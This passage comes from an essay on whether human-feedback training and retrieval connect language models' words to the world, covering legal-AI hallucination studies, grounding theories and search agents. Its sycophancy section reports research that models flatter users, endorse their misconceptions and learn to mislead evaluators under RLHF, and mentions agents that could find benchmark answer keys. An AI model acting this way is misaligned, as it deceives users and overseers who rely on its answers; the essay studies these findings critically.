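The paper summarises this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which goes further than the experiment supports. The 57% is how often the model cited a document with a planted phrase, so the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much higher or lower. The model may also have taken the answer from the original passage and cited the altered one as well. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that adding text could change how the model arrives at its answer. A more direct test would be to change the relevant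 fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition for faithful citations, but their experiment tests only whether irrelevant additions attract citations.

### Errors in legal research tools

Legal research is a demanding test of retrieval because lawyers need sources that exist and support what they are cited for. In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its Lexis+ AI product. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters tools and to GPT-4 without retrieved documents. They registered the questions in advance and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

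Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The Westlaw tool appeared to be built on GPT-4, so these two give the closest comparison with and without retrieved documents, though a rough one because the products include other processing that their makers don't describe. A tool with a low hallucination rate can still give unhelpful answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and fully accurate ones to only about a fifth.

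The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could often suggest why a tool had hallucinated. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar phrase with an unrelated meaning. The Westlaw tool cited a relevant Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Similarly, a public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) says that both companies' tools often cited cases that did not support the stated rule.

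In another error, the model seems to have relied on its training instead of the retrieved documents. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the change. The old standard probably appears much more often in the training text, which could explain the answer. But outsiders can't see which parts of the articles the model received, and it may not have received the relevant passages.

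Magesh and colleagues also suspect that the Westlaw tool added its citations after generating the statements. Such citations would be unfaithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense even if they were correct. Several times the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because a filter removed citations to overruled cases but not the rules taken from them.

More recent tools have scored well. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products with ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. According to LLRX, ChatGPT was 80% accurate and the legal products 78% to 81%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four tools outperformed lawyers using traditional research methods. But ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the study mostly compared different kinds of retrieval. Vals AI also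 used different questions and scoring from Magesh and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't measure progress between 2024 and 2025.

A randomised trial by Schwarcz and others, which LLRX also describes, did include a tool without retrieval. Law students' work with Vincent AI, which uses retrieval, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. Work done with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, had better analysis but more hallucinations. This fits the view that retrieved documents reduce hallucinations, but the two tools also differed in other ways.

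*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. It also mentions a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker doesn't measure an error rate, since the count also rises as more people use AI and as courts get better at noticing hallucinations. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), which counted just over 400 such cases at the time, attributes most of them to consumer chatbots, so most are not evidence against retrieval in legal products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) adds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers only particular tools and tasks, so a buyer can rarely find a recent error rate for the product they are considering.

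### A different function or a different input

A function is a rule that gives an output for each input. If f is the function that a network computes, a chatbot without retrieval uses f(question), and a chatbot with documents in its prompt uses f(question + documents). Retrieval changes the input but not the function, just as a calculator gives different answers for 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 using the same rule for addition.

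Editing the document store changes the function that the whole product computes from the user's question to the answer, but it changes only the input to the network. This is true even of the large improvement in Lewis and colleagues' system when they gave it the right copy of Wikipedia, because a change in input alone can produce a very large change in output.

kNN-LM leaves the network's function alone as well, and changes only what the system does with the output. RETRO is different, because its new attention steps and weights make it a network that computes something new. But that change happens once, during training. After that, each new document is just another input. The same is true of models that developers train by reward to search, since the training changes the weights and the pages they later find do not.

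Retrieval also differs from human feedback training in its effect on prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues and Borgeaud and colleagues both found that retrieved documents improved their systems' predictions of human text. The tuned versions of Llama 2 predicted such text worse than their base models did. A base model with retrieval is therefore still a text predictor, with more text to base its predictions on. When documents are added to a tuned model, it remains a policy for producing answers rather than a predictor of human text, and the documents become part of its input.

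## Judging whether human feedback connects words to the world

Tuning could change a model's target, mechanism and function without connecting its words to anything outside text. Whether human feedback makes that connection is a question about referential grounding, which philosophers and cognitive scientists debated long before chatbots existed.

### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His example is a person who knows no other language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one string of unfamiliar characters leads only to more unfamiliar characters, never to a horse or a river. Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols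 to things the system can perceive. He and his colleagues later found that about 1,000 words learned directly from the world would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, so they argue that learning which words follow which is not enough to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts sending replies. Because the octopus has never seen a coconut, it can't tell from the signals alone which ones are about coconuts.

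Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that current chatbots often answer such questions plausibly. But the worry would remain even if the castaways never noticed the switch, since the octopus's messages would still seem to mean something only because the castaways read them that way.

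The octopus resembles a base model, which is trained without human feedback. To add feedback, suppose the castaways build the catapult that the octopus describes, then send a long beep if the coconut flies and a short one if it doesn't, and the octopus adjusts its replies to get more long beeps. In one sense the octopus still has only signals, but one of them now depends on whether a coconut flew, whereas the others depended on how English speakers talk. People who disagree about whether human feedback connects words to the world mostly disagree about which of these two facts matters.

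### How much a rating can carry

Very little information passes from the raters to the model. A contractor who ranks nine answers chooses one of 362,880 possible orders, which amounts to about 18.5 bits. The rankings for the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model therefore contain at most about 76 kilobytes, the size of a 13,000-word text file. GPT-3, the model that was fine-tuned to make InstructGPT, had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

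So a model can't learn much geography from ratings. If ratings connect its words to the world, they must do it mainly by selecting among things the model has already learned from text.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such selection can be enough. They first distinguish five relations that people call grounding, shown here for the word "Burundi".

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
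|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The word and the country |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and a sensory or motor representation | The word and a remembered view of Lake Tanganyika |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Burundi" and "Rwanda" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | A traveller and a clerk check that they mean the same country |
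| Epistemic | A representation and stored information | The word and an encyclopedia entry |

Only referential grounding connects a word to the country itself. A remembered view of the lake is itself a representation, so we would still have to explain what makes it a memory of that lake. The same is true of a related word or an encyclopedia entry, and two speakers can agree on a meaning only if their thoughts are already about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore reject Harnad's solution, which ties one representation to another. They make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning.

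A chatbot's words also refer in a sense that is easier to explain. "Burundi" on a printed sign names Burundi because English speakers use the word that way, and a chatbot's output could likewise inherit its reference from earlier speakers. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that this inheritance may explain how a model's words are connected to past human uses. The harder question, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call the vector grounding problem, is whether the lists of numbers inside the network are about anything, regardless of how readers interpret the output.

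They don't claim that a model with such states understands language, knows anything or is conscious. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges and arguably represent them, but nobody thinks those neurons understand edges. So even if their argument succeeded completely, it wouldn't resolve everything that many people in the dispute want settled.

### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions from teleosemantics, a family of theories in which what a state is about depends partly on what it is for. The first condition is that the state carries information about what it is about through some chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. This condition alone is too easy to meet, since every effect carries information about its cause. It also leaves no room for error, since smoke without a fire might mislead someone but isn't itself mistaken.

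The second condition is that a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information for the system to use. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but pumping is their function because it kept animals with hearts alive. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026), a critic of the argument, describes the standard example from perception. A frog's visual system fires when a fly passes, and the frog strikes. Firing at a pellet is an error, because frogs with this detector survived by catching flies. Selection can also happen through learning, within one animal's lifetime.

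A base model plausibly meets the first condition without any human feedback. People who had visited Burundi or looked at maps wrote about it, its location affected what they wrote, and training on their text affected the model's weights. This causal chain is long, but many human thoughts are also connected to their subjects through long chains. For example, most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have never been near it.

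The second condition is harder to meet, because a base model succeeds whenever it predicts the text, even if the text wrongly puts Uganda south of Rwanda.

### Where human feedback enters

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for the second condition uses a simplified case. Judges compare an instruction-tuned model's answers only by how much truth and falsehood they contain, and DPO then makes the preferred answers more probable. If a state inside the network carries information about where Burundi is, it helps produce answers the judges prefer, so the training favours it. The state then has a function, and how well it performs that function depends on geography as well as on text.

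The model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts could still have states whose function is to track facts, just as a frog that misses half its flies still has a fly detector. The model also still predicts tokens, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call its proximate function. They call tracking the world a possible ultimate function, much as a bank clerk can press keys in order to move money.

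The weakest step in the argument is the claim that rewarding answers selects internal states. Du and colleagues found that tuning hardly changed a model's direction for truth, so in that case the useful state seems to have existed before tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that selection also preserves states, and that this one persisted because it helped. But when training is short or a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, most states will persist whether they help or not. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with raters who reward truth and one with raters who ignore it, and check whether the state weakens in the second copy.

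### How the argument changed after 2023

Human feedback has become less prominent in successive versions of the argument. The abstract of the April 2023 preprint singled out models fine-tuned with RLHF as capable of solving the problem. A 2025 revision widened this to preference tuning in general, including DPO, and added a separate argument that pre-training alone might be enough in limited domains. The abstract of the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), doesn't mention feedback and concludes that language models can meet both conditions, even without images or a robot body.

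The argument from pre-training is that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that has to predict many descriptions can save capacity by keeping track of the situation itself. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They found directions inside the network that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or empty. When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

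Othello suits this argument unusually well, because the position on the board determines which moves are legal. Most writing is much less constrained by what it describes. A sentence about Burundi may be true, mistaken or part of a novel. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore expect the argument to hold only in some domains.

In a later post for the Brains Blog, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière still describe the argument from fine-tuning as their most straightforward and the argument from pre-training as more tentative. They also note that fine-tuning has become more central to what models can do since 2023, and that robotics has produced better examples. Models such as Google's Gemini Robotics train on images, movements and task descriptions together, which selects some of their internal states for helping a robot to act successfully. Attaching a camera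 or a robot arm to a finished language model would not select its internal states in this way.

If the argument from pre-training is right, prediction already connects some of a model's words to the world before any training on human feedback. Feedback could still create connections in domains where prediction had not, and it would change what counts as a mistake. A model tuned for truth makes a mistake when it places Uganda south of Rwanda, no matter how many web pages contain the same error.

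### Raters who check a map and raters who like confidence

Everything in the argument from feedback depends on what the raters reward. Suppose a user asks which country is south of Rwanda, and the starting model gives one of four answers. One group of raters looks at a map and gives a reward of 1 to any answer that names Burundi, and 0 to the rest. A second group doesn't check anything and gives 1 to any answer without "I think". With β = 0.5, the formula for the optimum gives these probabilities:

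| Answer | Starting model | After map-checkers | After raters who like confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Burundi." | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| "I think it's Burundi." | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| "It's Uganda." | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| "I think it's Uganda." | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Feedback from the map-checkers raises the share of right answers from 70% to 95%. Feedback from the other raters lowers it to 62%, because the confident mistake becomes much more common. Both groups live in the world and have beliefs about it, and the training algorithm is the same, but only the first group's rewards depend on where Burundi is. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly limit their claim to domains where preference tuning has emphasised factual accuracy.

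The two groups could also produce similar results. If the starting model sounded confident only when it was right, rewarding confidence would also raise accuracy. The training would still have selected for tone, but this would show only on questions where an answer's tone didn't match its accuracy. So a model can become more accurate after human feedback without having been selected for accuracy.

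Real raters fall somewhere between these groups. OpenAI told the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Even a rater who wants to reward truth may rely on memory or judge an unfamiliar claim by how well the answer is written.

### What research on flattery shows

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five chatbots across four kinds of task in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They also found that, in the human comparisons developers use for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing answer that endorsed a misconception over a correct one.

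In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that human feedback training made their models no better at answering questions about long passages or writing programs. The training had selected for answers that looked right, so people with limited time to check were more likely to accept wrong ones. The rate of such errors rose by 24.1% on the reading test and 18.3% on the programming test.

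Flattery doesn't prove that feedback is to blame, because base models flatter too. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models repeated a user's stated opinions at similar rates with and without reinforcement learning. Text prediction could encourage this, since people often talk to others who agree with them. Stronger evidence that the reward can cause flattery came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the main reward, which had limited flattery.

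Feedback that rewards approval can still connect a model to the world, because approval is part of the world. To agree with users reliably, a model has to track what they believe, and by Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, a state selected for tracking those beliefs would be about them. A model trained only to please could therefore have a grounded state about a user's opinion of Rwanda's neighbours but none about the neighbours themselves. The evidence on flattery limits what feedback can ground, but it doesn't show that feedback grounds nothing.

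Actual raters reward both truth and agreement, so both have probably shaped many of the model's internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about specifying a state's exact content, because we should judge a theory of content by what it explains. This is reasonable for a frog, where it matters little whether the detector is for flies or for small dark moving things. It's less satisfying for a chatbot that tells a mistaken user "You're right, it's Uganda". The chatbot has made an error if the relevant state is for tracking geography, but it has worked properly if the state is for tracking what the user wants to hear.

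### Whether the raters carry all the grounding

Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection and that a causal chain runs from the world through text to the model. But he objects that training selects for acceptable language. A frog whose fly detector fails goes hungry, so the animal that represents the fly also needs it. A language model trains on text, and its standard of correctness comes from the raters. A rater compares an answer with beliefs formed by living in the world, but the model receives only a score, so he thinks it doesn't acquire the rater's grounding.

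Part of this objection is that someone else sets the model's standard of success. That alone can't rule out reference. A police dog trained to find explosives has no use for them, and its handler decides when to reward it, but when the dog sits down next to a suitcase, it can still be right or wrong about whether there are explosives inside. The more serious part of the objection is that the model never encounters Burundi, whereas the dog smells the explosives for itself.

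Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon comes to mean a place where they would die without a suit, but the model still suggests that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu argues that the model's states follow text about a world and would begin to change only when the settlers' own writing entered its training data.

Human feedback is an exception to that last claim. The settlers could rate the suggestion as bad without writing anything, and enough bad ratings would train the model to stop making it. The suggestion was bad because of the Martian atmosphere. Cojocariu would correctly answer that the settlers are still the only ones in contact with Mars. But the example shows less than he wants, because out-of-date states can still be about something, just as a map of Earth is still a map of Earth when someone carries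 it to Mars.

The comparison with uranium also has a weakness. Someone who has never seen uranium has handled metal and felt heat, and can build on that experience, just as Harnad's 1,000 words support the rest of the dictionary. A model trained only on text has no such words to build on. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their post that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case. It is an obstacle to reference for Harnad, but not for them, because their two conditions don't require any direct contact.

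Cojocariu thinks grounding takes more than contact, and that organisms achieve it through their own experience, one encounter after another, before language is involved. A child has already met cats, and cares about them, before learning the word "cat". He concludes that no test in language could distinguish a grounded system from a sufficiently skilled ungrounded one. Human feedback clearly fails his standard for grounding, as would any other training on text. But this standard is about experience and concern, which Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that models had.

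Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, raised the opposite problem, that their conditions may be too easy to meet. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as an oven's thermostat, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If selection by people is enough, such a controller may represent temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they think representation requires little, which would make their conclusion about chatbots more plausible and less exciting.

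### Whether a chatbot makes assertions

Even if a model's states are about Burundi, its output might not be an assertion that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A thermometer has the function of carrying information about the temperature, but it doesn't assert anything, as a weather forecaster does. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are. The people it deals with must also be able to sanction it, they argue, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

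Butlin and Viebahn think a base model fails the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness may be enough to meet it, for largely the same reason Coelho Mollo and Millière give. So feedback can make a real difference, provided it rewards correctness. The raters who liked a confident tone would produce a model whose outputs have less claim to be assertions, even though they sound more like them.

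Butlin and Viebahn think tuned models still fail the second requirement. A low score during training can resemble a sanction because it makes similar answers less likely, but it usually comes from a contractor or a reward model rather than from the person who was misled, and the model has no standing among other speakers to lose. People can still be answerable for what a chatbot produces. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice about bereavement fares that its website chatbot gave a customer. Butlin and Viebahn allow for cases of this kind, in which someone uses an AI system to make assertions by proxy.

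### Training history or the finished product

In these accounts, the nature of a model's outputs depends on how developers trained it. In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that this gives human feedback too large a role. He found it odd that a relatively marginal procedure, which isn't the reason these models are impressive, should determine whether a model's states are about anything. The rankings behind InstructGPT, only 76 kilobytes of data, illustrate the objection.

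Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system has states that are about things doesn't depend on how impressive it is. Many simple animals have such states, and a complicated system might have none. This seems right, because a small addition can change what counts as success without adding any skill. For example, a single sentence telling golfers that the highest score wins would make every good shot a bad one.

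Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a stranger consequence of their view. Suppose someone creates a network with random weights that happen to match a finished chatbot's exactly. The two networks would give every answer with the same probability. On their view, the chatbot's states could still be about Burundi, while the copy's would be about nothing, because no process had selected them for anything. If the copy had instead reached those weights through a lucky course of pre-training, it would have whatever grounding pre-training can provide but lack the part that came from feedback.

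Shanahan gives more weight to the finished model than to how it was trained. He reached this conclusion about a network built entirely from ratings, and by the same reasoning the accidental copy deserves the same description as the original. The disagreement is somewhat indirect, because his 2022 paper is about belief, and he takes no position in it on whether language models' words have meaning. But one of his reasons for denying that a bare model has beliefs is that it can't check its words against an external reality. Feedback during training doesn't change that, because the model can't consult the raters' map once training is over.

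If what a network's states are about depends on its training history, examining its weights or answers could never be enough to establish what they are about. We would also need to know who rated the answers, what their instructions were and whether they checked the facts, and developers publish little of this for their strongest models. Someone who only wants to know which country is south of Rwanda can ignore the issue, since two identical networks are equally reliable whatever their histories. The history is still useful for predicting how a model will behave on questions nobody has tested. For example, a user who knew that the raters had rewarded a confident tone would have good reason to check the model's answer against a map.

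## Judging whether retrieval connects the model or the wider system to the world

After training, a model can't consult the map its raters used. In a chatbot with search, the software can instead fetch a page that places Burundi south of Rwanda and add it to the model's input. The page supports the chatbot's answer, but this leaves open whether it also helps make the answer refer to Burundi.

### Support from a page and reference to a place

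Given two prompts from Shanahan's 2022 paper, a model may complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first answer is true because of an event on the Moon, and the second because of what Tolkien wrote in a novel. The bare model produces likely words in both cases. Search wouldn't separate them either, since it would find good pages for both. A source can therefore support a statement about a place that doesn't exist. Conversely, someone who complains about a flat bicycle tyre is talking about the tyre, even though no document mentions it.

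A retrieved page is more text, but unlike a model's weights, it can depend on the present state of the world. Suppose the local library starts closing at five instead of six. A librarian edits the page of opening hours, the software fetches it, and the chatbot's answer changes the same day. The weights also carry information that reached them through text, but only text from before the training data ended. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, the page adds a new causal chain from the library to the answer. It doesn't give any state inside the network the function of tracking opening hours, because only training or some other selection process could do that.

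### Bender's papier-mâché and the reply from testimony

In the lecture *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) argued that retrieval doesn't fix chatbots, because "papier-mâché of relevant documents/good data is still papier-mâché". In other words, piecing together text from reliable documents doesn't make the result reliable. Bender gives the underlying reasoning in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that chatbots only manipulate the form of language, and that readers supply the meaning because they reflexively imagine a mind behind fluent text.

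Some errors fit this description well, such as the legal research tool that cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided. But Bender also said in the lecture that when a chatbot's output is correct, this is "just by chance". That claim is hard to defend, because the accuracy of Lewis and colleagues' system depended systematically on its documents. It named political leaders far more accurately with a copy of Wikipedia from the right year than with one from the wrong year. If Bender means only that nothing in the chatbot understands the documents, she is restating her conclusion without supporting it.

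Two of her other objections are about what people do with a chatbot's answers, so they would stand even if retrieval did connect its words to the world. She thinks a chatbot that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, presumably because people would stop checking it. She also thinks that even a perfect chatbot would take away people's chance to refine their question and compare sources.

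One reply to the papier-mâché argument is that people also get most of their facts from text and from each other. Few people who know that Burundi is south of Rwanda have crossed the border. Shanahan counts consulting Wikipedia, reading a book and asking someone knowledgeable among the ordinary ways to find out whether a statement is true. If reading is an acceptable way for a person to check a fact, it seems arbitrary to dismiss it for a chatbot just because the chatbot retrieves text.

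But Shanahan's list also includes looking for oneself, and people can combine these methods. Someone who finds two atlases that disagree about a border can ask a person who lives there or, in principle, go and see. They also learned words such as "south" and "border" partly by moving around. A chatbot with search can check text only against more text. So the reply shows that a statement can be about the world even when the speaker got it from a page, but not that pages are enough for a system that has never had anything else.

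### Shanahan's ladder

Shanahan focuses more on belief than on reference. He holds that something can have beliefs about the shared world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from that world. He then considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and also edits its language model's weights to keep the predictions accurate. Most chatbots with search don't edit the weights. He finds it more natural to speak of beliefs in this case, but only for the whole system, because the language model inside it is "still just a sequence predictor" with no more access to the external world than before. He argues that a person who looks up Burundi changes more than a record in their head of which words follow which, because they live in a world they share with other speakers.

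Shanahan's hierarchy of systems runs from the bare model through chatbots and tool users to robots. An example from his 2024 paper helps compare them. Someone points to a pot across the room and asks whether it is full of water.

The bare model is passive, and Shanahan thinks it is misleading to speak of its beliefs at all. If asked how full a particular pot is, a simple chatbot can reply but can't go and look. A chatbot with search can't check either, because retrieval reaches only what people or instruments have already recorded, and nobody has written a web page about how full that pot is. A robot could walk over, look into the pot and change its answer, as a person would.

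Systems that accept images are just above simple chatbots on the ladder and below systems that can search. A photograph of the pot would help, but Shanahan warns that a model trained on a fixed collection of pictures and captions may have learned only a correlation. It might produce "This is a picture of a dog" because the picture contains a kennel. He has some doubts even about robots. In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, a language model scored how useful each possible action would be, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill. A separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate whether the action was currently possible, and the system combined the two scores. The language model had still learned its words from text alone. Shanahan therefore doesn't say at which rung belief begins, and he recommends caution even at the top.

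### Why credit the whole and not the part?

In a chatbot that looks things up, the search engine only matches queries to pages. The model selects the relevant information and writes the answer, and in many products it also writes the query. If the system has found something out, it seems odd to say that the model hasn't, since it performed most of the steps.

However, the main part of a system can contribute most to an ability without having that ability on its own. An engine provides the power to move a car, but it can't carry anyone by itself. Similarly, a model needs a source of new evidence to revise its answers, and without search or other input it can't find out this afternoon's opening hours, however capable it is.

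Shanahan goes further and claims that the model inside the system has no more access to the world than it ever did. This is true of the weights, which are the same with and without search, but it is misleading about the running model, whose activations now depend on a page that someone edited this morning. A brain also needs eyes and hands to reach Wikipedia, but we don't conclude that it has no access to the page. Shanahan could answer that we normally attribute beliefs to people and not to their brains. That is a good reason to reserve the word "belief" for the whole system, but it doesn't show that the model inside it has no access to evidence.

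Some critics argue that a language model can't revise anything because its weights stop changing after training. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post, replies that models since GPT-3 have been able to learn from information in their input, and that outside storage and tools have greatly extended this ability. A revision made this way disappears when the conversation ends unless the software saves it. We can therefore attribute the revision to the model, but any lasting memory of it to the wider system.

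Two of the people who coined "stochastic parrot" also separate the model from the product. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell distinguished AI systems from language models in a blog post and said that AI systems are not stochastic parrots. In her lecture, Bender divides a chatbot into a model that predicts likely words, a system design that favours outputs human raters would score highly, and a chat interface. So she agrees that products have components besides the model, but she doesn't think adding documents fixes them. She also places the raters' influence in the system design, although in InstructGPT and its successors it changed the model's own weights.

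Adding components to a system doesn't always add evidence. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* describes the writer's attempt to extend the parrot metaphor to "stochastic flocks", systems in which copies of a model such as Claude regulate other copies. The writer later hesitated over the extension, partly because of Mitchell's post. Such a group may catch more mistakes than one copy, but if the copies share the same weights and have no tools, none of them can supply the others with this afternoon's opening hours. A search engine can, because its results depend on something that no copy wrote.

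We can judge more carefully how much of an ability comes from the model and how much from its tools by replacing one part at a time. If the ability survives a change of search engine but not a change of weights, it belongs mainly to the model, while the opposite result means it belongs mainly to the tools. We can run something close to this test on models trained by reward to search, read and search again, which combine reward training with retrieval.

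### Training a model to search

OpenAI's WebGPT, an early example from 2021, gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. Its developers first trained the model to imitate people who searched, collected quotations and wrote answers. Other people then compared pairs of answers, and the developers used their choices to train a reward model. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. In that version, the network had learned to search by imitation, and the wider system used the human judgements only to select among finished answers.

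Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to search. The model writes some working text and can then write a query between two special markers. The software pauses the model, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds the three best passages to the transcript and lets the model continue. The model can take up to four steps, each of which can be a search or an answer. It receives a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the recorded one, and 0 otherwise.

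Nobody scores the queries. A query becomes more likely if the transcripts that contain it tend to end in right answers. The probability of a transcript has two factors:

p(transcript) = p(model's text | everything before it) × p(search results | queries)

Training can change only the first factor, but by changing the queries it also changes which results the search returns. Suppose one query leads to a right answer 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, and before training the model writes the worse query nine times out of ten. It will be right 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). If after training it writes the better query nine times out of ten, it will be right 74% of the time, even though it reads the passages no better than before.

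Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the loss when they train Search-R1. The network can therefore use a page of Wikipedia without being penalized for failing to predict it, as it would be in pre-training. If the passages counted, reinforcement learning would also train the model to produce whatever passages had come before right answers. When they included the passages, the average score on seven sets of questions fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

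The table gives that average for different versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Set-up | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Tuned model, no documents | 18.1% |
| Tuned model, documents supplied once | 30.4% |
| Tuned model, prompted to search as it reasons | 20.6% |
| Model trained by reward, no search | 27.6% |
| Model trained by reward to search | 43.1% |

The two set-ups in which the model chose its own searches used the same document store, search method and number of passages per search. Prompting the tuned model to search did worse than handing it documents, while training a model to search did much better than either, so much of the skill of searching is in the weights. The model trained by reward without search scored only 27.6%, so the result depends on the documents as well as the training.

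The comparison is imperfect because the last two rows started from the base model and the others from a tuned one. When Jin and colleagues trained the tuned model to search, it scored 38.5%. The trained searcher could also collect more passages than a model that received documents once. But familiar questions don't explain the gain, because on the five sets that supplied no training questions, the trained searcher averaged 42%, compared with 30% for the model that received documents once.

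### Search agents in 2026

Newer agents search for much longer. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question that takes several searches. It asks for the release year of a film whose cast includes the actors who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in the 1969 version of *The Italian Job*. Any two of these actors have appeared together in several films, so an agent has to combine all three clues to identify *The Dark Knight Rises*, released in 2012.

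Chen and colleagues first trained two Qwen models to imitate successful searches, then trained them on labels that marked whole searches as desirable or undesirable, and finally used reinforcement learning. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find information on the web, the score rose from 18.3% to 66.5% for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 52.0% to 80.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

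Some of that gain came from the surrounding software, because the trained agents checked their own finished searches and tried again if a search failed the check. Without this step, on a fixed sample of 200 questions, the larger model scored 65.0% after imitation, 66.5% after the labels and 75.5% after reinforcement learning. The tools were the same each time, so we can credit these improvements to the weights. But reinforcement learning lowered the score on a Chinese version of the test by almost 4 points.

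Chen and colleagues describe their main scores as measurements of the "model–harness system", where the harness is the software around the model. They warn that changing the search tool, the retry rules or how the software shortens long transcripts can greatly change a score even when the model's weights stay the same. They also blocked pages that contained the test's questions or answers, because an agent could otherwise have found the answer key and given an answer fully supported by a source without working anything out.

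Comparisons between published scores therefore need care. *SearchArt* (2026) lists BrowseComp scores for OpenAI's models that rise from 54.9% for GPT-5 to 84.4% for GPT-5.5, but such figures don't show how much came from better models and how much from better tools. *CAFE* (2026) keeps the documents and search method fixed. On a version of BrowseComp built for this purpose, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact matches only from 4.4% to 7.7%, so training to search doesn't make every small model good at research.

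### What the reward connects the searcher to

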